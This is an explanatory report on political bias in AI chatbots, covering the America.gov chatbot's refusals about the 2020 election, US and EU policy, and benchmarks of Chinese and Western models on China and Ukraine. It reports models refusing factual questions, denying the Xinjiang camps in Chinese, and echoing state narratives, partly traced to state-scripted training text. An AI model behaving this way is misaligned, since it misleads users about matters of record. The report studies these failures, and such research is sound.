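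The refusals were also inconsistent. At about 9:15 that morning, the chatbot refused to tell a reporter who won the 2020 presidential election, who attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021 or where Barack Obama was born.

In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, the reporter's own account, Lotz (2026) adds that an editor in New Jersey also got refusals, while the chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was answering Lotz's questions again.

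Nobody outside the government knows why. Weissert's report ran under a headline blaming the White House, but the evidence for that is mainly the timing. The White House told reporters only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information. The General Services Administration, which Lotz asked about the chatbot's guardrails, didn't immediately respond. No explanation appears to have followed.

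David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. The question of who won an election may be so close to the model's threshold for refusing political questions that whether it answers depends partly on chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle the question differently. And America.gov stores some answers for up to two hours, so one user may get an old answer while another gets a new one. Rumman Chowdhury, head of an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said the guardrails could also be shaping the output to suit the president or his party.

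The innocent explanations account well for the differences between users on 30 September. They are less convincing for the launch, when the chatbot answered questions on several subjects and then, within a few hours, refused them. An edit to the system prompt or a new filter would explain that more easily, but its purpose could have been to keep the chatbot to its job of helping with passports and benefits rather than to protect the president. It's also unclear why the chatbot started answering again.

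Whatever the cause, the refusals illustrate the critics' point. In one, the chatbot described election results as "political commentary". The result of the 2020 election is on the official record, and a model that follows the truth-seeking principle should be able to state it. Yet a model that avoids the subject can also seem neutral. M-26-04 doesn't specify which principle matters more in such a case and, unlike China's standard, it doesn't limit refusals.

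The memo is also poorly suited to a government that steers its own chatbot. Its main penalty is ending a vendor's contract, which an agency could do if Google or xAI had caused the refusals and wouldn't fix them, but no vendor would be at fault if a federal employee wrote the instruction. Users could report the refusals, but the reports would go to the government or its suppliers.

For now, anyone who gets a refusal from America.gov can ask another chatbot or look up the result. The site will matter more from early 2027, when, according to Lotz, the government plans to let people use it to complete forms, applications and renewals.

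### Testing Chinese models for Communist Party narratives

American foreign policy is easier to see in the government's AI evaluations than in its purchasing rules. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the AI industry's main federal contact for testing. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models. CAISI's tasks also include assessing the state of international competition and the "malign foreign influence" that could arise from using adversaries' AI, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

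That announcement, from September 2025, covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones. It lists how often the models repeated inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives, alongside their cost, their performance and how easily attackers could hijack them. An agent that sends phishing emails on an attacker's instructions is a security failure in any country, but a model that calls Taiwan part of China fails by the American government's standards and meets the Chinese government's.

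Such a test is reasonable because people who build products on DeepSeek's models should know whether China's political restrictions still affect the answers. CAISI also limited the measure to narratives it judged inaccurate or misleading, and tested American models on the same narratives.

But the mandate isn't neutral between countries, since it requires CAISI to look for foreign influence in adversaries' models but not for American government narratives in American ones. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", which is a trade and foreign-policy argument even if the measurements are sound. The evaluation doesn't oblige developers to change anything, so it is more like the Taiwanese security bureau's public warning than China's filing system.

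The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that focuses on national security, wants consumer law to cover foreign influence too. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) criticizes the FTC's proposal for overlooking governments that flood the web with material for models to learn from and cite. It asks the FTC to make companies tell users when an answer relies heavily on sources from an adversarial state. Companies wouldn't have to remove the material or decide whether it was true.

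A label would give users useful information, but somebody would have to decide which states are adversaries. FDD names Turkey and Qatar, along with China, Russia and Iran, among the countries that try to influence models with state-controlled propaganda. Turkey is a member of NATO, and Qatar hosts a major American air base. If the FTC had to keep a list of adversaries, a consumer protection rule would depend partly on diplomacy.

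### The European Union

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify what models should say about territory or diplomacy, and neither does the code of practice for general-purpose models that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models and requires their developers to always assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

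Harmful manipulation is the only one of these that is close to being political. It covers models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people, perhaps through a foreign propaganda campaign. But the code addresses how a model persuades people and doesn't favour any side in a dispute. The Act also refers to risks to "public security" and "society as a whole", which are about as broad as the phrases in Vietnam's law, so a future regulator could try to stretch their meaning.

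EU sanctions are more directly connected to foreign policy. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned broadcasts by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and it has since banned other outlets. Article 2f of Regulation 833/2014 also prohibits operators from enabling, facilitating or otherwise contributing to the broadcast of these outlets' content. The article mentions the internet but not chatbots.

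It is unclear whether a chatbot that cites RT breaks this ban. FDD refers to a 2025 investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue into chatbots that surface Russian state media. In 2022 the Commission told Google that search engines could not show users in the EU links to RT and Sputnik, or even short descriptions of their content. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that searches the web and summarises an RT article for someone in France could also breach the ban. But the Commission was giving its own interpretation, and no EU court appears to have decided whether the ban applies to chatbots in this way.

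The ban depends on the source of a claim, not the opinion it expresses. A chatbot could break it by citing RT for a football score, but could say that Crimea is Russian without breaking it if the claim didn't come from a banned outlet. The ban would also be hard to apply to a model that learned RT's arguments in pre-training and repeats them without a citation. A developer can handle the obvious cases by excluding the listed sites from web searches for European users, but would probably miss some copies of the articles on other sites.

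## How differently do models from different countries answer?

In almost every published test, Chinese models asked about China refuse to answer or repeat Beijing's position more often than American and European models do. The measured gap depends heavily on what the test counts. An American government agency found a difference of two or three percentage points between one DeepSeek model and its American rivals in English, while a German company found that six Chinese models gave balanced answers 17–41% of the time, compared with 70% for an American one. There is much less evidence about other subjects, such as the war in Ukraine or the history of the Cold War.

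### 145 questions about Chinese politics

One of the most detailed studies is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). In June 2023, the two researchers, of Stanford and Princeton, wrote 145 prompts in Chinese, all variations on "Please tell me about". They took their subjects from social media posts that China had censored, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They put every prompt to nine models in 100 separate conversations per model, though they couldn't complete that many at every setting for Ernie Bot.

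| Model | Origin | Year | Refusals in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% |
| Llama 2 (two versions), GPT-4 | United States | 2023 | At most 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 2023 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 2025 | 0% |

The researchers counted refusals by searching short replies for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", a method that agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time. They also counted "completely inaccurate" answers, meaning those that left out the key facts. DeepSeek had the highest rate of these, at about 22%. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at roughly 8%, within the 6–10% range of the GPT models.

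One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This could be censorship, or it could be a hallucination by a model trained on little text about him. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish the two.

The standard for accuracy is also quite low. An answer about Gao Yu had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. An answer that added that she deserved it would presumably still pass. The study therefore measures missing information much better than it measures state-aligned answers.

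Thirty of the 145 questions were about less sensitive subjects, such as the 1911 Revolution, the law against domestic violence, and Xi Jinping. The researchers chose subjects that people in China can discuss at least within limits, and checked that Baidu, a Chinese search engine, returned information about them. On these questions the gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering questions.

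Xi can count as a less sensitive subject here because a Chinese model can safely answer "Please tell me about Xi Jinping" with an official biography. According to the supplement to Pan and Xu, BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, such as the 1989 protests, followed by ethnic issues, such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans. It rarely refused questions about leaders and policies. A question about whether Xi should step down might have given a very different result.

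Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The comparison between languages is imperfect because the English prompts are not literal translations. The Chinese prompt about the famine of 1959–61 uses the mild phrase "three years of difficulty", while the English one asks about the "Great Chinese Famine". The Chinese prompt about the events of 1989 calls them the "June Fourth incident", while the English one mentions a massacre. If blunter wording makes a refusal more likely, the study understates the effect of language.

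The main weakness today is the age of the models. Seven of the nine date from 2023 and the other two from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. A low refusal rate in a newer model wouldn't necessarily mean it had become more open, since Yang and colleagues found that state-aligned framing rose across four generations of Qwen while refusals fell.

### The American government's tests

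CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, measures how much models agree with official narratives instead of how often they refuse to answer. Its first test had 190 free-response questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. For each question, CAISI calculates the percentage of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that the answer agrees with, then averages the percentages.

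Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models scored 2–3%. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, summarised the results for all three DeepSeek models by saying they echoed four times as many misleading narratives as the American ones. The ratio sounds more dramatic than the percentages, but both can be correct because four times a small number is still fairly small.

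A model can score low without being informative. A bare refusal contains no talking points, so by this definition a model that declined every question about Tiananmen Square would presumably score lower than one that gave a long answer containing a single official claim.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in four languages. CAISI reported that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese figure was about the same as that of DeepSeek R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. CAISI had added questions and talking points since its earlier tests, so it warns against comparing these figures with earlier ones, such as V3.1's 12%.

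CAISI's two 2026 reports on Chinese models don't include the narrative test, and neither gives a reason. The May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers cost and nine benchmarks in fields such as mathematics and software engineering. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, adds tests of how the model handles hijacking attempts and requests for help with cyberattacks or sensitive biology, but no questions about Taiwan or Tiananmen. Evidence on how current Chinese models answer political questions therefore comes mostly from companies, academics and campaigners.

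### The newest models

On 28 September 2026 the German AI company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the study, explains that Aleph Alpha sorted answers by whether they were balanced, repeated the Chinese Communist Party's position, dodged the question or refused to answer. Six models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to 17–41% of the questions, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small, from France. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to answer about two thirds of the questions.

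Claude and Mistral Small differ almost as much as the best and worst Chinese models do. Claude's unbalanced answers may have been refusals or evasions rather than propaganda, since all three counted as unbalanced. But Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, an American model, gave the party line in 17% of its answers.

On general questions unrelated to China, the Chinese models were mostly balanced, but there were exceptions. Asked about censorship in the United States, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly even account. It ended by defending China's management of the internet as a way to protect social stability and national security, a change of subject that a user might not notice.

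Jarvis AI points out that Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies and benefits commercially if Chinese competitors look bad. This is a good reason to be careful with the results, though Aleph Alpha published its method and sample answers, so others can check them.

Two weeks later the benchmarking company Vals AI reached a more mixed conclusion in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026). It asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions and placed their answers on a scale from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). Some Chinese models criticised Beijing openly. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began with "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and human rights organisations.

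A model's nationality also predicted its answers less reliably than one might expect. Vals AI's main chart appears to list models in order of score. Most Chinese models are near the pro-China end, but South Korea's Solar Pro 4 is above several of them, and China's MiMo V2.6 Pro is below Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Vals AI and Aleph Alpha both found that DeepSeek's newest models refuse many political questions, while other recent Chinese models usually answer and often endorse Beijing's position. In some of Vals AI's ordinary work tasks, models, including OpenAI's latest image model, also inserted official wording that implies Taiwan is part of China.

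Answers also depend on the setting. Chinese models generally gave answers less favourable to Beijing when told that a company in the United States was using them, and in most cases they did the same when run inside software for coding agents. A single score therefore can't describe how a model will behave in every product built on it.

### The language of the question

In Vals AI's tests, most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, but the differences were much larger in Chinese models. *Model Audit*, a follow-up to the study by Waight and colleagues, also reports that every commercial model tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

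The differences can be very large. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read four models' Chinese-language answers to 32 politically sensitive questions. They found the Chinese Communist Party's framing in 30 of Qwen's answers (94%) and 25 of DeepSeek's (78%). With only 32 questions, replacing a few could have changed these percentages noticeably.

A European model can have the same problem. In November 2026, the French writer Mendès France published *Europe, we have a problem*, a test of models that European companies offer, based on more than 4,400 answers in three languages. When asked in Chinese about camps in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, Mistral Medium denied in 69 of 70 answers that the camps existed. It never did so in French or English, but there were only ten answers in those languages. In 2 of 138 answers, American models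 denied that the camps existed.

Mistral Small, from the same company, had the highest score that Jarvis AI reports from Aleph Alpha's benchmark. The two tests used different models and different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. But a company that chose Mistral for its Chinese-speaking customers because of the 92% score could be disappointed by the model's answers.

Unlike the other tests, the one in *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen gave almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. This test used the companies' chatbots, where a filter might block a subject in every language. It also used just over 100 prompts on about 30 topics, or roughly one prompt per topic in each language, which is too few to detect anything but a big difference.

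### Hosted chatbots and downloaded copies

CAISI downloads open-weight Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, so its results leave out any filters developers add to their services. Pan and Xu mostly used programming interfaces, which also differ from what the public sees. In manual tests, they found that Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes proposed a new topic and then erased the previous conversation, which neither downloaded models nor programming interfaces would show.

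A hosted service's filter can make a model seem more restrictive than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how often 19 models comply with requests involving harmless political claims and requests involving claims critical of China. Kimi K3's compliance was 64 percentage points lower for the China-critical claims, but Moonshot's interface blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer. If the benchmark counts these as refusals, the filter could account for up to 28 of the 64 points, and someone running a downloaded copy would see a smaller gap.

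Some of the political lean remains even without a filter. CAISI found official narratives in its own copies of DeepSeek's models, much as Yu did in the version on Hugging Face.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates this. The study put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to DeepSeek-R1 and to a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service, then compared their answers with those of other models. R1 stood out in all ten categories, but Amazon's copy didn't. Amazon may run the model with different settings or instructions, and the study also scored answers differently from CAISI. It is hard to say why the two versions differ until somebody compares them under the same conditions.

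The form of the question can change the result too. When Vals AI forced models to answer yes or no, some scores changed substantially, and models were much more likely to reason about what answer the tester expected. This may matter for Mendès France's result, because some of Mistral Medium's denials were just the Chinese word for "no". The model might have been less categorical if asked to write a paragraph on Xinjiang.

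### What to do with refusals

A test of political lean needs a rule for scoring refusals. Vals AI's charts let readers count a refusal as 0 (neutral), count it as +1 (pro-China) or leave it out. This choice can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, Model A refuses 60 of 100 questions and gives 25 pro-China answers and 15 critical ones, while Model B never refuses and gives 65 pro-China answers and 35 critical ones. Model B ranks as more pro-China if refusals count as 0 or are left out, but Model A does if they count as +1.

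| Treatment of refusals | Model A | Model B | More pro-China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 | +0.10 | +0.30 | B |
| Count as +1 | +0.70 | +0.30 | A |
| Leave out | +0.25 | +0.30 | B, slightly |

Each way of scoring refusals is reasonable for some purpose. Someone worried about propaganda may not mind a refusal, because it makes no false claim. But a student who asks about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown learns nothing from a refusal, and the Chinese government gets the silence it wants. Leaving refusals out shows how a model answers when it does answer, but hides how often it refuses. This choice especially affects how DeepSeek compares with other Chinese models, because DeepSeek refuses so often.

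Some tests combine refusals and state-aligned answers in one figure. Mendès France reports that GLM, a Chinese model that Mistral also offers, gave propaganda or refused to answer 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% of the time in English. These totals are useful as a warning, but a buyer can't tell from them whether the model would mislead users or just refuse to answer.

A model may also refuse a request for reasons unrelated to China. In *InfoOps Bench*, Claude Opus 5 complied with only 70% of the harmless political requests but 83% of those critical of China, which suggests general caution about politics. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless political requests but only 18% of those critical of China. The gap between its two rates shows that China is the reason for the refusals, which the 18% alone would not show.

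Several studies therefore include control questions. Pan and Xu used their 30 less sensitive questions as controls. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* asked another 100 questions about sensitive American topics, and R1 answered these much like the other models did. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* paired each of its 32 sensitive prompts with a parallel control prompt and tested both sets on 46 models. Differences in how models treated the two sets were concentrated in Chinese models, and the study reports no difference for nearly all leading Western models.

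The test found no difference at all, but with only 32 prompts it could have missed a real one. A model that treated one in twenty sensitive subjects differently would have about a one-in-five chance of showing no difference in a test of that size.

The same study offers another way to tell political censorship from caution. Chinese models tended to refuse subjects such as Tiananmen however mildly the question was worded. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, refused more as the wording became more extreme, as one would expect of a model trained to avoid inflammatory content.

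### Questions about other countries

Most of this research tests whether models favour China, so it can't show whether they favour other countries. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tried to test this in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, using 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, they gave a model a neutral description and two statements, each from a different country's point of view. The model had to choose one statement, reject both or accept both as equally correct.

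The results for the 14 events involving the United States and China were:

| Model | American account | Chinese account | Both correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (United States) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (United States) | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% |

None of the four models preferred the Chinese account, not even Qwen. GigaChat also chose the American account over the Soviet one in 64% of cases. We can't infer much from this about GigaChat's position on today's Russia, whose government has its own version of history and a greater interest in current events. Each row is based on only 42 answers, because the researchers ran each event three times.

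The models' preferences weren't very stable. When the prompt named the country behind each statement, GigaChat chose the American account 14% of the time, down from 71%, and mostly called both correct. When the researchers swapped the country names, Llama rejected both statements 76% of the time. Asking the models to be unbiased changed little. Telling them to answer as a "Chinese patriot" made all four choose the Chinese account at least 93% of the time, so a short instruction can outweigh a model's default preference.

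Whether the test measures bias is also debatable. It treats a consistent preference for one country's account as a problem, but sometimes one account is more accurate. For example, the events include the Korean War, which began when North Korea invaded the South. If one statement denied this, choosing the other would be correct. The researchers wrote the descriptions and statements largely from Wikipedia, with some help from Grok, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini. They concede that this may favour Western versions of history. One of them works for the AI division of Sber, which makes GigaChat.

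There is little systematic evidence on how models answer questions about the war in Ukraine. The Ukrainian organisation Policy Genome put seven questions to six models from different countries. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were mostly accurate, but several of its Russian ones endorsed Kremlin talking points. Seven questions are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that the language effect isn't limited to Chinese.

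The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) found that DeepSeek described Estonia's return to independence in 1991 and the riots of 2007 fairly neutrally, but became more evasive and ideological as the questions approached the present. CEPA reports that in the Estonian tests, a reply about the killings in Bucha included the unprompted statement that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". When CEIAS asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries, some similarly recited Beijing's official positions and occasionally didn't mention the country in question at all.

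American models, like DeepSeek, made it easier for users to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* reports that in the Board's test of ten models, they refused on average 14% of requests for critical material about countries with strong protections for speech and 34% about repressive ones.

### Who decides what a neutral answer is?

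Every test also depends on somebody's idea of a good answer:

| Test | Who set the standard | What a good answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | Two academics at American universities | Contains the key facts |
| CAISI | The American government | Doesn't repeat party narratives that CAISI considers misleading |
| Aleph Alpha | A German AI vendor | Gives a balanced account |
| Vals AI | A benchmarking company | No single right answer; measures agreement with Beijing |
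| *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* | The other models in the comparison | Resembles their answers |
| Salnikov and colleagues | Researchers at Russian institutions | Doesn't consistently prefer one country's account |
| Oversight Board | The board itself, using Freedom House's ratings of countries | Is equally willing to criticise any government |

These standards conflict. If a model answered "Is Taiwan a country?" with just "yes", it would repeat no party narrative, so CAISI would not mark it down, but Aleph Alpha might well call the answer unbalanced. An answer that described the dispute without taking a side would probably satisfy both, but it could have failed Ko's February test, which required a model to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty.

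Vals AI is unusually open about its assumptions. It counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, supports government authority, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". The scale measures agreement, and official positions can be true, so the model with the lowest score isn't necessarily the most accurate. A model that correctly reported a fall in poverty might move towards +1, the pro-China end of the scale, while one that exaggerated Beijing's abuses would move towards −1.

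Comparing models with each other requires no answer key, but it treats the majority's answers as the standard. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* uses mostly Western models for comparison and acknowledges that Eastern ones could give different results. If the group included enough Chinese models, GPT might stand out instead.

Even with an agreed standard, somebody has to apply it to thousands of answers. Pan and Xu's accuracy measure matched human judgement 83% of the time. Many other tests use a language model as the judge, which can add its own bias. In *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, the model with the least biased score was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is closely related to the judge. The write-up mentions this as an explanation for the score.

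Alibaba's qwen3-32b also scored as far less biased than MiniMax's M2.7 on that test, but in Vals AI's chart the newer Qwen3.8 Max appears closer to the pro-China end than MiniMax M3. The two tests used different models, questions and judges, so the reversal may come from a change in either company's training or from differences between the tests.

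## Do the differences come from regulation, training data or later tuning?

All three probably contribute. American models answer more favourably about China in Chinese than in English, most likely because of their training data, since no Chinese regulator tests them. When Chinese and American models answer in the same language, the differences between them probably come more from post-training. Nobody has yet measured how much of that post-training is due to regulation.

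### What each explanation predicts

| Cause | Which models should lean | In which languages | When the lean should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules | Those whose developers have to comply | Every language the rules cover | Wherever the developer complies: data, post-training or filters |
| Text shaped by state media | Any model that learned from the text, wherever its developer is | Mainly the language of the controlled media | In pre-training |
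| Developers' own choices | Some companies' models but not others', even within one country | Depends on the post-training | In post-training |

Regulation, training data and later tuning overlap as explanations because a regulation can change a model only through what its developer does. If a political lean appears during post-training, the company may have been following the law, trying to please customers, or acting on its employees' own views.

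### State-scripted text in training data

Waight and colleagues examined the influence of state media in six studies, published together in *Nature* in May 2026. They started with two collections of text closely controlled by the Chinese state: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training set made from web pages.

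The 3.1 million matching documents made up 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX and outnumbered documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

Documents counted as a match if their five-word sequences overlapped substantially, so a match didn't have to be a complete copy. Two research assistants read pairs just above the threshold and thought that 86% and 95% of them, respectively, involved copying. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer couldn't remove most of this text by blocking those sites.

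State control also removes text from the web. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, argue that a model trained on the remaining text may be less likely to express the censored views. They found evidence of this in every model they tested.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in the models' output. They chose 1,000 typical 20-word phrases from the state-controlled text, gave each model the first ten words and checked how closely it reproduced the rest. Five GPT and Claude models closely reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the endings. They did at least as well on the state-controlled phrases as on common phrases from other Chinese web pages, even though the state-controlled phrases were less predictable. The text was therefore probably in the models' training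 data, but this test can't show whether it affected the opinions they express.

Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the paper, and colleagues have since repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write four times as much. They also now accept a match anywhere in the response, which is more likely when the response is longer. Larger models also tend to memorise more of everything, so the increase doesn't mean that companies are using more state media.

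### The Llama 2 experiment

To find out whether state media changes a model's answers, the researchers needed a model whose training they could alter. They used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pre-training on three different sets of Chinese documents, producing three versions:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years
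- ordinary web pages that didn't match the state-controlled text.

All three versions then received the same English post-training so that they could answer questions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama model that had received only the post-training.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so. So training on more Chinese text of any kind had some effect, and the government's scripts increased it.

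The researchers continued training to 64,000 examples and asked each version in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on web pages both said it was. The version trained on unscripted state-controlled news said it was not and called the political system a hybrid. The version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages, especially those that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

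This is the best evidence that state-scripted text can bias a model, because the researchers changed only the text used in training. But it doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. Llama was trained on the articles last, just before post-training, and the researchers caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents influence a model more. In ordinary pre-training, the same articles would be mixed with far more text of other kinds.

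### Chinese and English answers

If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that the nine research assistants comparing them couldn't tell which language each came from. The assistants judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 wasn't just more positive about everything in Chinese.

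When a language model judged the answers, the gap was wider for larger models. Claude Opus's Chinese answer was the more favourable one 88.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. Some models' Chinese answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea. The result for China was similar on 952 real user questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

The researchers changed only the language of the question, so the language must have caused the difference in tone. Why it did so is less certain. People who write in Chinese may describe China more positively even without government direction, and American companies may do less post-training in Chinese than in English.

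Language also doesn't explain why DeepSeek's models differ so much from American ones. DeepSeek-R1 gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in both languages. In the tests of newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers were more favourable in Chinese only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China.

*Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares nine models in the same language. *Model Audit* found that V4 Pro favoured China the most in both languages, with about 40 times the average model's odds of doing so. These results leave out questions that a model refused in either language, and V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions. Chinese-language state media can't easily explain such a strong lean towards China in English, unless DeepSeek's English training data is also very different from its rivals'.

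### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tests for the same pattern outside China. It covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so local media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models about each country's government, in both the national language and English.

The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour the people in power. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable. *Cross-National Audit* describes the same pattern in newer models. India and Vietnam are in the group with the least press freedom. Russia isn't among the 37 countries, presumably because too many Russian speakers live elsewhere.

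This is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text they may have online. But the pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. That makes it unlikely that models are just more polite about governments in some languages than in others.

The six studies provide different kinds of evidence:

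| Study | Kind of evidence | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Search of a public training set | Descriptive | Whether the text affects answers |
| Completing official phrases | Indirect | Whether the text affects answers |
| Further training of Llama 2 | Experiment on training data | The size of the effect in commercial models |
| Chinese and English questions | Experiment on the language of the question | Why language matters |
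| The same comparison with real users' questions | Experiment on the language of the question | Why language matters |
| Press freedom in 37 countries | Correlational | Whether media control is the cause |

Together, they make a good case that state media already influences American models, but they don't show that any government intended this. The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence of deliberate attempts so far, though they expect governments to try.

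### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) extended the comparison of languages to the war in Ukraine. In September 2026, three models (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements. In one pair, the first statement attributes the war to NATO's expansion and the second to Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, producing 67,200 scores in total.

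Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The result can range from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to +100 (fully pro-Russian). Every language came out on Ukraine's side, but by different margins:

| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese (Simplified) | −42.7 |
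| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

Chupilkin then gave each country the average score of its official languages. Countries whose languages were less favourable to Ukraine tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). They also tended to support Ukraine less in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183 countries) and to give it less aid relative to the size of their economies (0.71 across 41 donors).

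A developer's nationality can't explain these gaps, because they appear within each model. Propaganda in the training text might, but Chupilkin didn't trace any.

Part of the pattern could simply reflect models' poor grasp of some languages. A model that understands a language poorly may rate opposing statements about the same, which moves the score towards zero and makes its answers in that language look friendlier to Russia. The countries at that end of the scale include the Central African Republic, Mali, the Maldives and Laos, some of whose languages have relatively little text online. This wouldn't explain the scores for Russian or Mandarin, which models handle well.

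### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent argue in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026) that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. They tested the base and chat versions of seven open-weight models. The base versions have had only pre-training, while the chat versions have also had post-training. Four of the developers are Chinese, two are American and one, Mistral, is French.

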